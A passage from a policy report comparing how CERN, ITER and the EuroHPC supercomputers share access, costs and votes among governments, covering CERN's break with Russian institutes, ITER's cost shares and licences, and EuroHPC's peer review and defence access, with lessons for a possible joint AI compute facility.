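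The Council suspended Russia's observer status at an extraordinary meeting on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June 2022 it said it intended to end cooperation with both Russia and Belarus when their agreements expired in 2024. Scientists from Russian institutes could keep working at CERN until then, but relations on the experiments became awkward. In spring 2023 the experimental teams decided to leave the names of Russian institutes out of the author lists on their papers.

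The Council confirmed the decision on 15 December 2023. CERN's cooperation agreements normally run for five years and renew for another five unless one side gives at least six months' notice (CERN, 2023), so Belarus and Russia would both have kept their place if the governments had not acted. The agreement with Belarus was due to expire on 27 June 2024, so the Council had less than two weeks left to give notice. Russia's expired on 30 November 2024, which gave the Council until the end of May.

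All relations with Russian institutions ended on 30 November, apart from those with JINR. Before the invasion, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN, including several hundred from JINR. By November, fewer than 500 users were affected. Many of them had lived near Geneva for years and would lose their visas when their connection to CERN ended. The rule applied to employers, so Russian and Belarusian nationals who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay.

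Colleagues spent more than two years helping people move. About 90 scientists found posts at institutes in Europe or the United States and could remain, according to Physics Today. CERN gave priority to people who would be hard to replace on the accelerator or the experiments, and to people who could not safely return to Russia. Some of the latter had signed statements against the Russian government. Scientists who went back could still be named on papers for a year. Around 100 doctoral students also had to leave, but they kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

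CERN had to replace Russian money as well as Russian expertise. Russia had been due to pay 2.3 million Swiss francs a year towards running the experiments and to supply equipment worth 50 million for upgrades to the accelerator and detectors. These sums are modest for CERN, which probably made the break easier. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's director for research and computing, thought other teams had taken over the necessary knowledge in most cases, but said science might suffer in some.

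### The exception for Dubna

The Council kept its agreement with JINR. JINR is legally an international organisation with 16 member countries, but Russia provides nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its employees. A physicist in Dubna who already worked with CERN could therefore continue, while a colleague at a Moscow university had to find a new employer or leave. However, CERN allows no new joint projects with JINR, and only JINR scientists already involved may take part in existing ones. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that the measures of March 2022 remain in place.

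Supporters of a complete break point out that Russian institutes endorsed the war. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, says that Russian institutes and JINR also do military and dual-use work. She counted at least 78 Russian institutes that collaborate with JINR and are under foreign sanctions for obtaining or trying to obtain goods for the Russian military. She also notes that Vladimir Putin visited JINR in June 2024 for a meeting on defence and security. The convention's ban on military work does not address her objection, because it does not extend to what CERN's partners do at home.

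Opponents of the break say that CERN exists partly to keep scientists from hostile countries in contact. Hannes Jung, a retired DESY physicist and CMS member, helped found the Science4Peace Forum after the invasion to make this case, and he values JINR as a remaining channel for contact. Sasha Glazov, a DESY physicist who grew up in Dubna, worries that young scientists who cannot work on the LHC may go to China instead or use their skills for the Russian military.

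Gerson Sher spent half a century promoting U.S. scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successor states. He shares the belief in science as diplomacy but supports a boycott of JINR if its scientists are helping the war effort. He distinguishes the Cold War from an actual war and expects relations to resume once the fighting ends.

Each side's case depends partly on effects that are hard to measure. The LHC's results are public, so excluding Russian institutes probably does little to keep useful knowledge from the Russian military. It does deny the institutes training, equipment and prestige, and it shows Ukrainian colleagues that CERN has taken their side. We also don't know how many young Russian physicists have moved into weapons work since 2024, or how many would have done so anyway. CERN's treatment of JINR is the hardest part of the policy to defend on principle, because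 if the objection is to institutes that support the war, their legal form should matter less than it did.

The LHC experiments adjusted before the agreements ended. JINR runs a large computing centre for CMS, and its capacity still counts as a pledge to the grid. By 2024, CMS was treating the centre as extra capacity that it did not rely on. It ran simulations there but no longer kept the only copy of any data on JINR's tapes, and other national centres supplied most of the tape it needed instead. CMS did not have to settle the political argument to prepare for the possibility that JINR would be cut off.

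Relations showed little sign of improving by spring 2026, when WLCG (2026) noted that there was no news on "connections with Russia" and that the grid would carry on as before. The quoted phrase may refer to network links or to the remaining computing centres. Russia has meanwhile remained a member of ITER.

### Who made the decision, and about what

The CERN Council, where governments vote, made the decision to end cooperation with Russia, not CERN's scientific committees. It was a foreign policy decision. The LHCC had not concluded that Russian physicists did poor work, and the scrutiny group had not found their computing centres wasteful. CERN's researchers had mixed opinions, but the Council did not need their approval. The scientists then reorganised their work around the decision.

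The decision was much easier because Russia was not a member. Russia could not vote against ending its agreement, and the Council could let the agreement expire. At the ESRF, where Russia was a member, the other governments do not seem to have expelled it. Partners in a joint AI facility would probably all insist on full membership, so the facility would be more like the ESRF than CERN in this respect.

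The rule also applied to institutes, not projects. CERN did not check whether any experiments might help Russia's army, and no experiment had to close because of its subject. Where a scientist works is usually a matter of record, so the rule was simple to apply and required no expert judgement about the research. Because it considered only employers, it also harmed scientists who opposed the war but could not find another job, while those who could change employers were able to stay.

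A government could copy this approach for AI compute by excluding all companies based in a rival country. It would still need a safety gate for everyone else, because a company from a friendly country can also train a dangerous model. CERN offers little evidence on how governments would respond to the gate's decisions, because its scientists have never had to tell a member state that a project it wanted for its army or its industry was too dangerous to run.

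## ITER: shares settled in components and knowledge before there is any machine time

ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, shows how rival governments bargain over a joint machine. Its seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy community. In 2006 they agreed who would pay, who would build each part and who could use the resulting knowledge. ITER has no experimental time to allocate yet, so it can't show whether rival governments accept a review panel's decisions.

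ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnets to confine a plasma, or gas of charged particles, hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. After its council met in June, ITER (2026) confirmed that the members are working to a schedule drawn up in 2024. According to slides by Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general, scientists will begin research in 2034, run the magnets at full energy in 2036 and start using deuterium and tritium, the fuel for fusion power, in 2039. Staff had installed seven of the chamber's nine sections by the end of November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two are due by mid-2027.

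### Who pays and who builds

The founding treaty is the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). The negotiators put the cost shares in separate documents, which the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) reproduces. Europe, as host, would bear 50 percent of the construction cost and each of the other six members 10 percent. These shares total 110 percent, so the negotiators made the extra 10 percent a reserve that members pay only if they all agree. Without the reserve, Europe pays five-elevenths and each other member one-eleventh. According to a later European Commission paper, France covers a fifth of Europe's share, so it pays as much towards construction as the United States.

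| Member | Construction cost | Components supplied (by value) | Operating cost | Votes during construction | Votes during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.5% | about 33% | 34% | 3 | 6 |
| Japan | 9.1% | about 16% | 13% | 1 | 3 |
| United States | 9.1% | about 8% | 13% | 1 | 3 |
| China, India, Korea, Russia (each) | 9.1% | about 8% | 10% | 1 | 2 |

The ITER Organization, which runs the project, buys the remaining 11 percent of the components from a common fund.

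ITER says that members make nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings. Each member's domestic agency orders these from the member's own companies. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, says in its fact sheet *What is the European contribution to ITER?* that one advantage of such contributions is that they do not depend on exchange rates. They also let governments spend the money at home, where their companies learn how to build fusion reactors.

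The members agreed a fixed value for each component in advance, in units each worth a million US dollars at 1989 prices. Russia's switches for the magnet circuits, for example, count as 69 units whatever they cost to make. A member therefore gains if it builds cheaply, and normally pays the difference if its costs overrun.

The negotiators divided the machine into about 90 packages, taking account of each member's capabilities and priorities. They split the superconducting cable for the main magnets among six members, although a buyer interested only in cost would probably have ordered it from one or two factories. Japan got 25 percent, Europe, Russia and Korea 20 percent each, the United States 8 percent and China 7 percent. Europe and Japan then wind the cable into coils, Japan makes most of the structures that hold them, and China makes the supports. This division gave all six members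 practical experience of making the cable.

Japan's large share of the components comes from a dispute over the site. Europe and Japan both wanted to host ITER, and by December 2003 the talks were deadlocked. Japan gave way in 2005. In return, Europe transferred some of its component work, worth about 10 percent of the construction cost, to Japanese suppliers. It also agreed to support a Japanese candidate for director-general and to accept a larger share of Japanese staff. Each side put €339 million into joint fusion projects in Japan. On a simple version of ESA's return coefficient, Japan scores 2 for components, Europe 0.8 and everyone else 1.

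### What members may do with the knowledge

Suppose a Korean company invents a welding method while making part of the chamber. Under the treaty's annex on intellectual property, the company can own the invention. But Korea must grant the other members a free and permanent licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research, so an Indian government laboratory would pay nothing. If an Indian company wanted to use the method in a commercial fusion plant, Korea would have to offer a licence on terms at least as good as it gives anyone else. Korea would not have to offer one to an Indian shipbuilder, because the treaty only encourages members to license inventions for uses outside fusion.

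The rules are weaker for knowledge that a company had before ITER. If the project needs an older patented method, the other members get a free licence for public research. They do not automatically get the company's trade secrets, although the ITER Organization can use these to build, run and repair the machine. For their own research programmes, members can only expect a supplier's "best efforts" to license the secret or sell them the part. This helps explain why so many countries wanted to make the cable themselves, since a patent licence does not teach their engineers how to run the factory.

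The licences could become awkward as fusion gains commercial value. ITER's *A key strategic technology for Europe* reports that the European energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, visited the site in September 2026 and said the EU should be the first in the world to commercialise fusion. Yet Europe must grant China and Russia the same licences on inventions from its ITER work as it must grant Japan. The treaty does let a member withhold technology if its own export-control laws forbid the transfer, and a government could probably use those laws to keep something from a rival.

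### Votes, vetoes and the cost of leaving

ITER's members govern it through a council, which tries to reach consensus on routine matters and holds a weighted vote if it can't. Under the rules drafted in 2006, a proposal needs six of the nine votes during construction. During operation it needs 11 of the 20 votes, cast by at least four members. Europe, Japan, Korea and the United States could therefore outvote China, India and Russia in either phase.

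The most important decisions require unanimity, including those on the total budget, changes to the cost shares, the choice of director-general, the admission of new members and amendments to the treaty. Any member can therefore veto them, even though six of the seven pay only about 9 percent each.

Europe cannot leave ITER because it is the host, but any other member has been free to give notice since 2017, ten years after the treaty took effect. Its membership then ends at the close of the following year. It still owes its full contribution to construction and, if it leaves after operation begins, its share of the cost of dismantling the reactor. All licences remain valid. A member that left now would mainly save its share of the running costs, and it would lose its part in the experiments it had helped to pay for.

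### No rule yet for sharing experiments

The treaty and its accompanying documents do not fix how members will share experimental time. The negotiators agreed only on general principles for a single research programme, with the best researchers from all members taking part. Visiting scientists will play an important role, and others will be able to follow experiments and use the data from home. Each member should be able to participate "in accordance with its relative contributions". ITER's separate research plan sets out the order of the scientific work but does not appear to divide that work by country.

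Members could interpret the phrase about contributions as a quota like ALMA's. A quota based on operating costs would give Europe 34% of experiment days, and Japan and the United States 13% each. If it were based on construction costs, Europe would get 45%, and Japan and the United States 9% each. Members could instead apply the principle to the number of scientists they send, and choose experiments on merit.

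The council approves each year's programme and does not need unanimity to do so, so governments could settle a disagreement about the experiments by a weighted vote. The treaty does not provide for a scientific committee whose ranking they would have to follow, though the council may set one up.

The nearest precedent is the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in Oxfordshire that ran from 1983 to 2023. From 2000, European fusion laboratories used it together in experimental campaigns. Their scientists proposed experiments, and the leaders of joint task forces combined the proposals into one programme and chose people from the laboratories to carry it out. Countries do not seem to have had fixed blocks of time. ITER's members could adopt the same approach, but JET's users already belonged to a common European research programme and had fewer reasons to distrust one another.

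### The price of dividing the work

When the members signed the treaty, they expected ITER to start operating in 2016 and to cost about €5 billion over ten years, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. Research is now due to start in 2034, 18 years later. Under the previous schedule, which dated from 2016, first plasma was planned for December 2025 and deuterium-tritium operation for 2035, according to Nuclear News' *ITER leaders propose a decade of work before D-D operations in 2035* (2024).

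Europe's costs have also grown. In 2001, planners expected Europe to contribute €2.7 billion to construction. By 2010 the limit was €6.6 billion for the years to 2020, and in 2017 the European Commission expected to pay another €10.3 billion between 2021 and 2035, according to Research Professional News' *Iter to cost Europe €10bn* (2017). *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion. These figures cover different periods and price levels, so they do not give an exact overrun, but the growth far exceeds what inflation would explain.

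Dividing up the manufacturing makes ITER harder to manage, and ITER itself says it adds to the project's complexity. The ITER Organization is responsible for the quality of every part, but a domestic agency usually holds the contract with the manufacturer. ITER's engineers help choose the supplier and check its work, and the treaty provides for a team of them in each member's territory. However, they normally can't give the supplier orders as a customer could. If they make a design change that makes a component much more expensive, the member supplying it can ask the council for a remedy.

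One supplier's problem can delay everyone, as happened with ITER's main vessel. In 2006 the negotiators assigned 80 percent of the vessel to Europe and 20 percent to Korea, and its sections must fit together precisely. According to Nuclear Engineering International, trying to meet the 2025 date would have meant running a machine with known defects, so ITER dropped that plan.

It is unclear how much of the delay comes from dividing the work. Bécoulet lists late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans as causes. Late or faulty parts are harder to deal with when seven agencies hold the contracts, but a single supplier could have caused them too. The other problems might have affected any large reactor. The cost figures do not separate these causes, so they give only an upper limit on the cost of dividing the work.

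Performance has improved recently. In November 2025, ITER reported that it was somewhat ahead of schedule and had spent less than planned in both 2024 and 2025. However, it measured this against the 2024 plan, which had already delayed deuterium-tritium operation by four years.

### Why Russia is still a member

CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in 2024, but Russia remains a full member of ITER. In November 2022 it shipped one of the machine's six giant magnets, nine metres wide, to France (Euronews, *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France*, 2022). The project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war, according to Research Professional News (*France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war*). In February 2026, www1.ru quoted Alexey Likhachev, head of the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, as saying that deliveries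 were continuing and that nobody questioned Russia's participation.

Much of this follows from the treaty, which has no article on suspending or expelling a member. To add one, the council would have to recommend the amendment unanimously and every member would have to ratify it, so Russia could block it, as could China or India. The council can also do whatever ITER's purpose requires, but only by unanimous decision. Leave Russia's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* reports that Jørgensen confirmed to members of the European Parliament in July 2025 that the EU could not exclude Russia. According to a summary carried by Ground News (2025), he added that Russia's influence was "minimised".

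But the lack of an expulsion clause does not explain why cooperation has continued so normally. The ESRF's convention has no such clause either, yet within weeks of the invasion its other members suspended new collaborations with Russian institutes. ITER, by contrast, signed a new agreement in 2026 with the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which ITER says covers joint research and the training of young scientists. The ITER treaty encourages such collaboration but does not seem to have required a new agreement during the war.

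Another explanation is that ITER needs Russian parts. Under the 2006 allocation, Russia is the only supplier of one of the ring-shaped magnets, the magnet switches and part of the divertor, which removes waste gas from the chamber. In *Russia's involvement in ITER* (2025), the Swedish MEP Alice Teodorescu Måwe called Russia's membership deeply problematic but wrote that excluding one party would endanger the whole project. Other countries could probably make the parts, but they would need time to set up production and pass ITER's quality checks.

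Relying on Russia has risks too. According to Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project*, the EU's auditors suggested that Russia's involvement would cause delays and raise costs, and ITER disputed this. If the other members cooperate with Russia mainly because they need its parts, we would expect them to become less accommodating once it has delivered everything. Russia was still making deliveries in early 2026, so it is too soon to tell.

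Low military value is a weaker explanation. Fusion doesn't use the materials that nuclear weapons inspectors track, and the treaty lets members use anything they obtain through ITER only for peaceful purposes. But CERN's research has little military use either, and governments still ended its cooperation with Russia. In 2006 the European Commission also acknowledged that some of ITER's technologies might have both civilian and military uses.

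Critics object to Russia's role in ITER partly because Rosatom represents the country. Rosatom helps run Russia's nuclear weapons complex and increasingly supplies conventional arms, according to *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Olena Lapenko (2026), in *The unpeaceful atom*, describes ITER as a sanctions exception for the company. As of mid-2023, the EU had also kept the wider nuclear sector out of its sanctions, which DW attributes to Hungary's opposition and Europe's dependence on Rosatom. That dependence may also have made the exemption for ITER easier to accept.

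Russia also had good reasons to stay. It would still have owed its construction contribution if it had left. ITER reported in 2025 that the head of Russia's domestic agency had told a meeting in Russia that the country was basing its national fusion programme on ITER.

The treaty and the need for Russian parts explain why Russia's position at ITER differs from its position at CERN better than military value does. At CERN, Russia had no vote and was easier to replace. If Russia is still a member of ITER when research begins in 2034, it will have 2 of the 20 votes on each year's experiments. A partner in a joint AI facility could protect itself as Russia has at ITER, by insisting on a veto and supplying something the others would struggle to replace.

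## European supercomputers: ordinary access by contribution share and peer review

The European Union and its member states share time on their joint supercomputers under rules set by law. The Union gets computing time in proportion to what it pays, and the countries that host the machines get the rest. The Union opens most of its share to researchers and companies across Europe, usually through peer review. Some of this time already goes to training AI models, so the reviewers handle the kind of workload that a review body for AI compute would see.

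### PRACE and its few hosts

The Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE) was founded in 2008. From 2010 it ran competitions for time on Europe's most powerful supercomputers, as EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* describes. PRACE owned no machines; a few countries, at first France, Germany, Italy and Spain, paid for them and gave PRACE some of the time. Its review worked much like the current one, in which technical staff check that a program will run well on the machine and scientists judge the research.

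A researcher whose country had no large computer could therefore win time on merit. This was good for science, but the hosts' taxpayers paid for hours that foreigners used, which left fewer hours for the hosts' own scientists. ALMA deals with this problem through regional shares and the ESRF by charging for heavy overuse, but PRACE depended on the hosts' willingness to keep giving time. The other countries were also in a weak position, because they relied on machines they did not own.

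In response, the EU buys part of each machine itself through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU, or EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg set up in 2018. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) lists about €3.1 billion from three EU programmes, and the participating countries have to contribute a comparable sum. EuroHPC's Governing Board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members, according to its *High-Performance Computing* (2026). PRACE ran the peer review for EuroHPC's first machines and handed over that task at the end of 2022.

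### What the Union's money buys

Articles 16 to 18 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) set out the main rules. The percentages below come from the original text, which the Council has since amended, most recently by January 2026.

The European Union pays up to half the cost of buying and running the largest machines and gets the same proportion of their time. For mid-range machines the maximum is 35 percent. The host country gets the remaining time, and if several countries host a machine together, they agree among themselves how to divide it. One such group hosts LUMI, in Finland. According to *EuroHPC JU systems access policies and procedures* (Axner, 2021), half of LUMI's time went to EuroHPC and 3.5 percent to Sweden. Even that small share gave Swedish scientists more computing power than Dardel, a supercomputer in Sweden.

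The Union's share of time on a EuroHPC machine is a common pool with no national quotas, unlike time at ALMA, which is all divided among regions. Researchers from any country can in principle win as much of the pool as their proposals deserve. Those from a host country can also use their national share, which gives them an advantage over researchers from countries that host nothing. The regulation spreads this advantage a little by making a host wait at least five years before it can bid for the next generation of the same class of machine.

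Hosts also take on risks. When electricity prices rose in 2022, the Czech computing centre and government bore the extra cost of running Karolina, the country's EuroHPC machine, according to EuroHPC JU's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2022* (2023).

The Union's share is free for public-sector researchers, for companies working on EU-funded research and, where appropriate, for small firms developing something new. For these users, the regulation makes peer review a "guiding principle" rather than an absolute rule. It separately provides for direct access for strategic, emergency and defence uses. Most users must share what they learn under open science rules, but small firms working on their own innovations are exempt.

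Companies can also buy time at market prices, without peer review. The regulation limits these sales to 20 percent of the Union's share of time on each machine, and the income helps pay EuroHPC's running costs. Sales may have been slow to start, since EuroHPC still described access as free of charge when it announced its 2024 deadlines.

The Governing Board must monitor how much of the Union's time goes to each country and each type of user. If one type of user gets too much or too little, the board may adjust the balance. If a country gets little time, the regulation suggests more training and support. The list of remedies is open-ended, so the board could perhaps do more, but these articles contain nothing like the ESRF's formula for favouring countries that have used too little time.

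Each host must also have a certified procedure for auditing users' time and send the board an audit report and usage data every January. An inspectorate for AI compute would want similar records, though with far more detail about what each program did.

### How much of a machine is open to competition

Suppose a large machine and a mid-range one each have 100 million node hours to allocate in a year. A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer, and a node hour is one hour's use of a node. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) allowed small firms working on AI up to 30 percent of the Union's time, and AI for science up to 25 percent. These ceilings apply to the Union's time as a whole, but suppose also that each machine reaches them. The table gives figures in millions of node hours.

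| Use | Large machine (Union pays 50%) | Mid-range machine (Union pays 35%) |
|---|---|---|
| Host countries | 50 | 65 |
| Union's part | 50 | 35 |
| – AI for small firms, at most | 15 | 10.5 |
| – AI for science, at most | 12.5 | 8.75 |
| – everything else | 22.5 | 15.75 |
| – everything else, if paying customers also take their 20% | 12.5 | 8.75 |

"Everything else" includes short test projects, any strategic access, and the traditional competitions in which a committee ranks proposals. If every ceiling were reached, ranked competition open to all of Europe would account for at most an eighth of a large machine's time. If the other routes used very little, that proportion could approach half. Until late 2024 it was probably closer to half, because the AI routes were new and small.

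### The ranked competitions

EuroHPC's access routes differ mainly in how much computing time they offer and how long the review takes. The dates in the table are for 2026 and come from IT4Innovations, the Czech centre that runs Karolina.

| Route | Deadlines in 2026 | Wait for a decision | How EuroHPC chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and development | Monthly | Up to 3 weeks | Order of arrival |
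| AI for science | Six a year | Up to 1 month | Pass mark, then order of arrival |
| Regular | 30 March, 4 September | Up to 4 months | Ranking |
| Extreme scale | 4 May, 19 October | Up to 6 months | Ranking |

Benchmark and development access give a team a small amount of time to test and improve its program. EuroHPC handles these requests in order of arrival because there are so many. Regular access is for large projects and extreme-scale access is for the largest. Both last a year. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call* lists four machines for the 2026 extreme-scale call: LUMI, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain and JUPITER in Germany.

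In the ranked competitions, staff from the computing centres and other technical reviewers check whether each project can run well on the requested machine. Outside scientists assess its excellence, likely impact and quality of planning. Rapporteurs and the chairs of panels for each field then combine the assessments, according to Guerreiro's *EuroHPC JU State of Play on Available Systems & Access Calls* (2024). For regular access, an Access Resource Committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals and recommends awards.

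This process is similar to the Webb telescope's and takes about as long. A team that applied for extreme-scale time in October 2026 may not start until April 2027. An astrophysicist can usually accept that wait because the physics will not have changed, but a company training an AI model may find that its plan is out of date.

### Replacing the ranking with a pass mark

In April 2024 EuroHPC opened a faster route for AI and data-intensive projects. Two experts review each proposal. They do not meet to settle their differences, and no panel compares proposals. Every proposal above a set score gets time, in order of arrival, until none is left. Award sizes are fixed in advance for each machine, so nobody has to judge whether a team needs 30,000 node hours or 50,000. The round that closed in November 2024 offered about 1.07 million node hours, roughly half of them on Leonardo.

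The current version works much the same way. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) provides for access within a month of the deadline and gives each project six months on the machine.

Most of the speed comes from judging each proposal against a pass mark instead of ranking them all. Each proposal then needs only its own two reviews. A ranking can't begin until all the reviews are in, so one late reviewer delays every proposal.

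Allocating time by order of arrival does more harm to the quality of the chosen projects when time is scarce. Suppose a machine has room for five projects, and eight teams apply, of which seven pass. A committee would choose the best five. Under order of arrival, the first five to pass get the time, even if the other two proposals were the strongest. If only five had passed, both methods would have chosen the same projects. EuroHPC now warns applicants that some machines may be unavailable because of high demand, so order of arrival probably keeps some good projects off the machine they wanted. It also favours teams that already know the system and can apply early.

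Using only two reviewers also makes decisions less consistent. Patat's study of ESO referees gives a rough idea of how much. If EuroHPC's reviewers disagree as much as ESO's do, and the pass mark rejects a third of proposals, a proposal that failed with one pair of reviewers would fail with a second pair slightly less than half the time. With six reviewers instead of two, it would fail again about six times in ten. EuroHPC's reviewers may be more consistent than ESO's, because deciding whether a project is sound is easier than deciding whether it is among the best.

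Under the 2025 policy, projects that already had EU research funding passed without further evaluation and went to the front of the queue. This saves experts from judging the same idea twice, although the earlier reviewers may have paid little attention to how much computing the project needed.

Small firms have three separate routes, all free of charge. "Playground" gives beginners a small amount of time, and "Fast Lane" gives experienced users a medium amount. Both handle requests in order of arrival, with no deadlines. "Large Scale" is for firms that need a lot of GPU time, and for these EuroHPC goes back to deadlines and a panel of experts. Winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, again pass without evaluation. EuroHPC therefore keeps its slower, more careful review for the largest requests, as ESO does by sending small requests to distributed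 review and large ones to panels.

None of these routes seems to include a check on whether an AI model might be dangerous. The AI for science call mentions ethical AI as a focus, but its three criteria are excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. By late 2024, the average award on the AI route was about 41,000 node hours. On Leonardo, where each GPU node has four Nvidia A100 chips, that would allow a training run of roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP with the chips running at half their top speed. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have to approve a run of that size. An average extreme-scale award on the same nodes would allow about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, above the treaty's general limit, though many of these awards go to simulations in fields such as physics and chemistry.

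### Who has won the time

EuroHPC JU's *Update on EuroHPC activities and MASP* (2025) gives the fullest results by country, covering the regular, extreme-scale and AI routes from December 2021 to October 2024. EuroHPC accepted 355 of 527 proposals (67 percent). The table shows the five countries that won most often, followed by a few others.

| Country of lead scientist | Proposals | Awards | Success rate |
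|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 108 | 86 | 80% |
| Spain | 59 | 37 | 63% |
| Germany | 52 | 36 | 69% |
| France | 43 | 30 | 70% |
| Sweden | 46 | 27 | 59% |
| Denmark | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| Finland | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Poland | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| All countries | 527 | 355 | 67% |

A success rate of two in three is very high compared with Webb, where fewer than one proposal in ten succeeds. Even so, EuroHPC reported that every working machine was fully allocated in 2022, when 50 projects received about 875 million core hours. Applicants may have asked for roughly what was available, or the committee may have cut the size of their awards. A committee that accepts most proposals has less need for a precise ranking, which makes the pass mark on the AI route easier to defend, at least while demand stays at that level.

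Italian scientists led almost a quarter of the winning projects, and 80 percent of their applications succeeded, against 64 percent of everyone else's. Italy hosts Leonardo, and its researchers may benefit from preparing on their national share of it. But Finland hosts LUMI and did poorly, and Slovenia hosts a smaller machine and won nothing from two applications, so hosting can't be the whole explanation. The figures also combine access routes that may have had different success rates, and Italian teams may have applied more often to the easier ones.

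The gap between older and newer members of the EU is more troubling. Scientists in countries that have joined since 2004 won only 20 awards from 44 proposals, a success rate of 45 percent. These countries have more than a fifth of the EU's population but received less than 6 percent of the awards, mostly because their scientists rarely applied. We cannot tell from the results alone whether reviewers undervalued their proposals or the teams had less experience with large machines.

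EuroHPC has responded by helping users, as the regulation suggests. It funds national competence centres that train people and advise local companies, and aims to have one in every participating state. This help does not change how proposals are ranked, but it works slowly, and a government whose scientists win nothing in the meantime has no guaranteed minimum. Such a government might tolerate this more easily than an ALMA partner would, because much of the money for the pool comes from the general EU budget rather than a national payment for a particular machine.

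Counting awards also hides big differences in size.

| Route | Awards | Node hours awarded | Average award (node hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme scale | 75 | 63.1 million | 842,000 |
| Regular | 226 | 29.8 million | 132,000 |
| AI and data-intensive | 54 | 2.2 million | 41,000 |

An average extreme-scale project used as much time as about 20 AI projects. A country with a few extreme-scale projects could therefore have received more computing time than one with many small awards, but the published figures do not break down the hours by country. The quick AI route accounted for 15 percent of the awards but only 2 percent of the hours. Its share has probably grown since, because the 2025 policy allowed far more AI work and the EU has been adding machines designed for it.

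The EU's auditors have so far published more about EuroHPC's finances than about who gets its computing time. The European Court of Auditors approved the 2024 accounts of all the EU's joint undertakings, including EuroHPC, and gave a positive opinion on their revenue and payments, according to era.gv.at's *ECA report gives green light to Joint Undertakings* (2025). These financial opinions do not assess whether the best proposals were given computing time.

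### Who signs off

The Governing Board, on which the Commission and the participating states sit, approves the selected proposals in the ranked competitions. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists a decision approving the twelfth round of regular access, published on 27 July 2026, and one approving the eighth round of extreme-scale access, published on 17 November. If these rounds closed on the spring deadlines, approval took about four months for regular access and six and a half for extreme-scale access, close to the promised times.

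There is no well-known case of the board changing the experts' list for machine time. The titles of its decisions would not reveal one, though, because they mention only the approval of "the proposals selected".

EuroHPC also gives research grants, and the board's powers over these are clearer. The board must base its selection on the experts' ranking, but may depart from it in justified cases to keep the set of projects consistent. Each participating state can veto the use of its own money for applicants in its territory on grounds of national strategic priorities. The articles on computing time provide neither power. One likely reason is that a grant often combines EU money with a government's own, while the common pool of computing time belongs to the Union.

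Even for grants, the board has sometimes followed the experts. In a 2022 competition for centres that adapt scientific software to the largest machines, ten of 16 eligible proposals passed the experts' thresholds, and the board kept all ten (EuroHPC JU's *Decision 21.2022 selection of proposals for funding Centres of Excellence* (2022)).

Someone who objects to one of EuroHPC's decisions has more options than an astronomer who objects to one of ALMA's. The regulation allows complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. Companies have also gone to court over EuroHPC's purchases. Lenovo challenged the choice of supplier for Leonardo, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in October 2022.

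The board writes the access policy and approves individual projects, and it has much more influence through the policy. In April 2025 EuroHPC published the board's fourth amendment to that policy, and two days later it opened the current AI for science call. By June the policy allowed the AI routes, which had previously used very little of the Union's time, to take up to 55 percent of it. Governments that wanted more AI and less traditional science on these machines could change how much time each competition had to give, without overruling any reviewers.

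## Strategic and defence access to European supercomputers and AI gigafactories

Governments can also put a project on a EuroHPC supercomputer without competing for time. The 2021 regulation allows this for projects the EU considers strategic, and for emergencies, security and defence. An amendment in January 2026 added rules for AI gigafactories, which are much larger facilities for training and running AI models. Private companies will control most of the computing time there. The lawmakers expected projects that would matter to defence ministries, and decided in advance how far peer review should apply to them.

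### Two routes around peer review

Both exceptions are in Article 17 of the Council of the European Union's regulation. Article 17(8) requires EuroHPC's Governing Board to write separate rules for projects "considered as strategic for the Union". These rules may depart from the usual peer review after an open call. Under the rules the board approved in June 2022, strategic projects get computing time without a call, and free of charge where appropriate.

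Article 17(9) goes further by providing that EuroHPC's executive director "shall grant" direct access when the Union requests it for essential emergency services, crisis management, or cases the Union considers essential to its security and defence. The board sets the conditions in advance, but the article gives it no vote on individual requests. The article also doesn't provide for expert review or list grounds on which the director could refuse. It doesn't specify who acts for the Union, though this is presumably the European Commission.

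The case for direct access is strongest in an emergency. A team that needs to forecast next week's flood can't wait up to four months for a decision on regular access. A defence project may have no such deadline and could run for years. The more likely reason to exempt it is secrecy, since a government would not want scientists from many countries to read the proposal. The article gives both kinds of request the same automatic approval, although only the emergency needs a decision within days.

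Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with EuroHPC's open science rules. Article 17 exempts small firms but not defence projects from them, so the board would have to address this in its detailed rules.

### How Destination Earth gets its time

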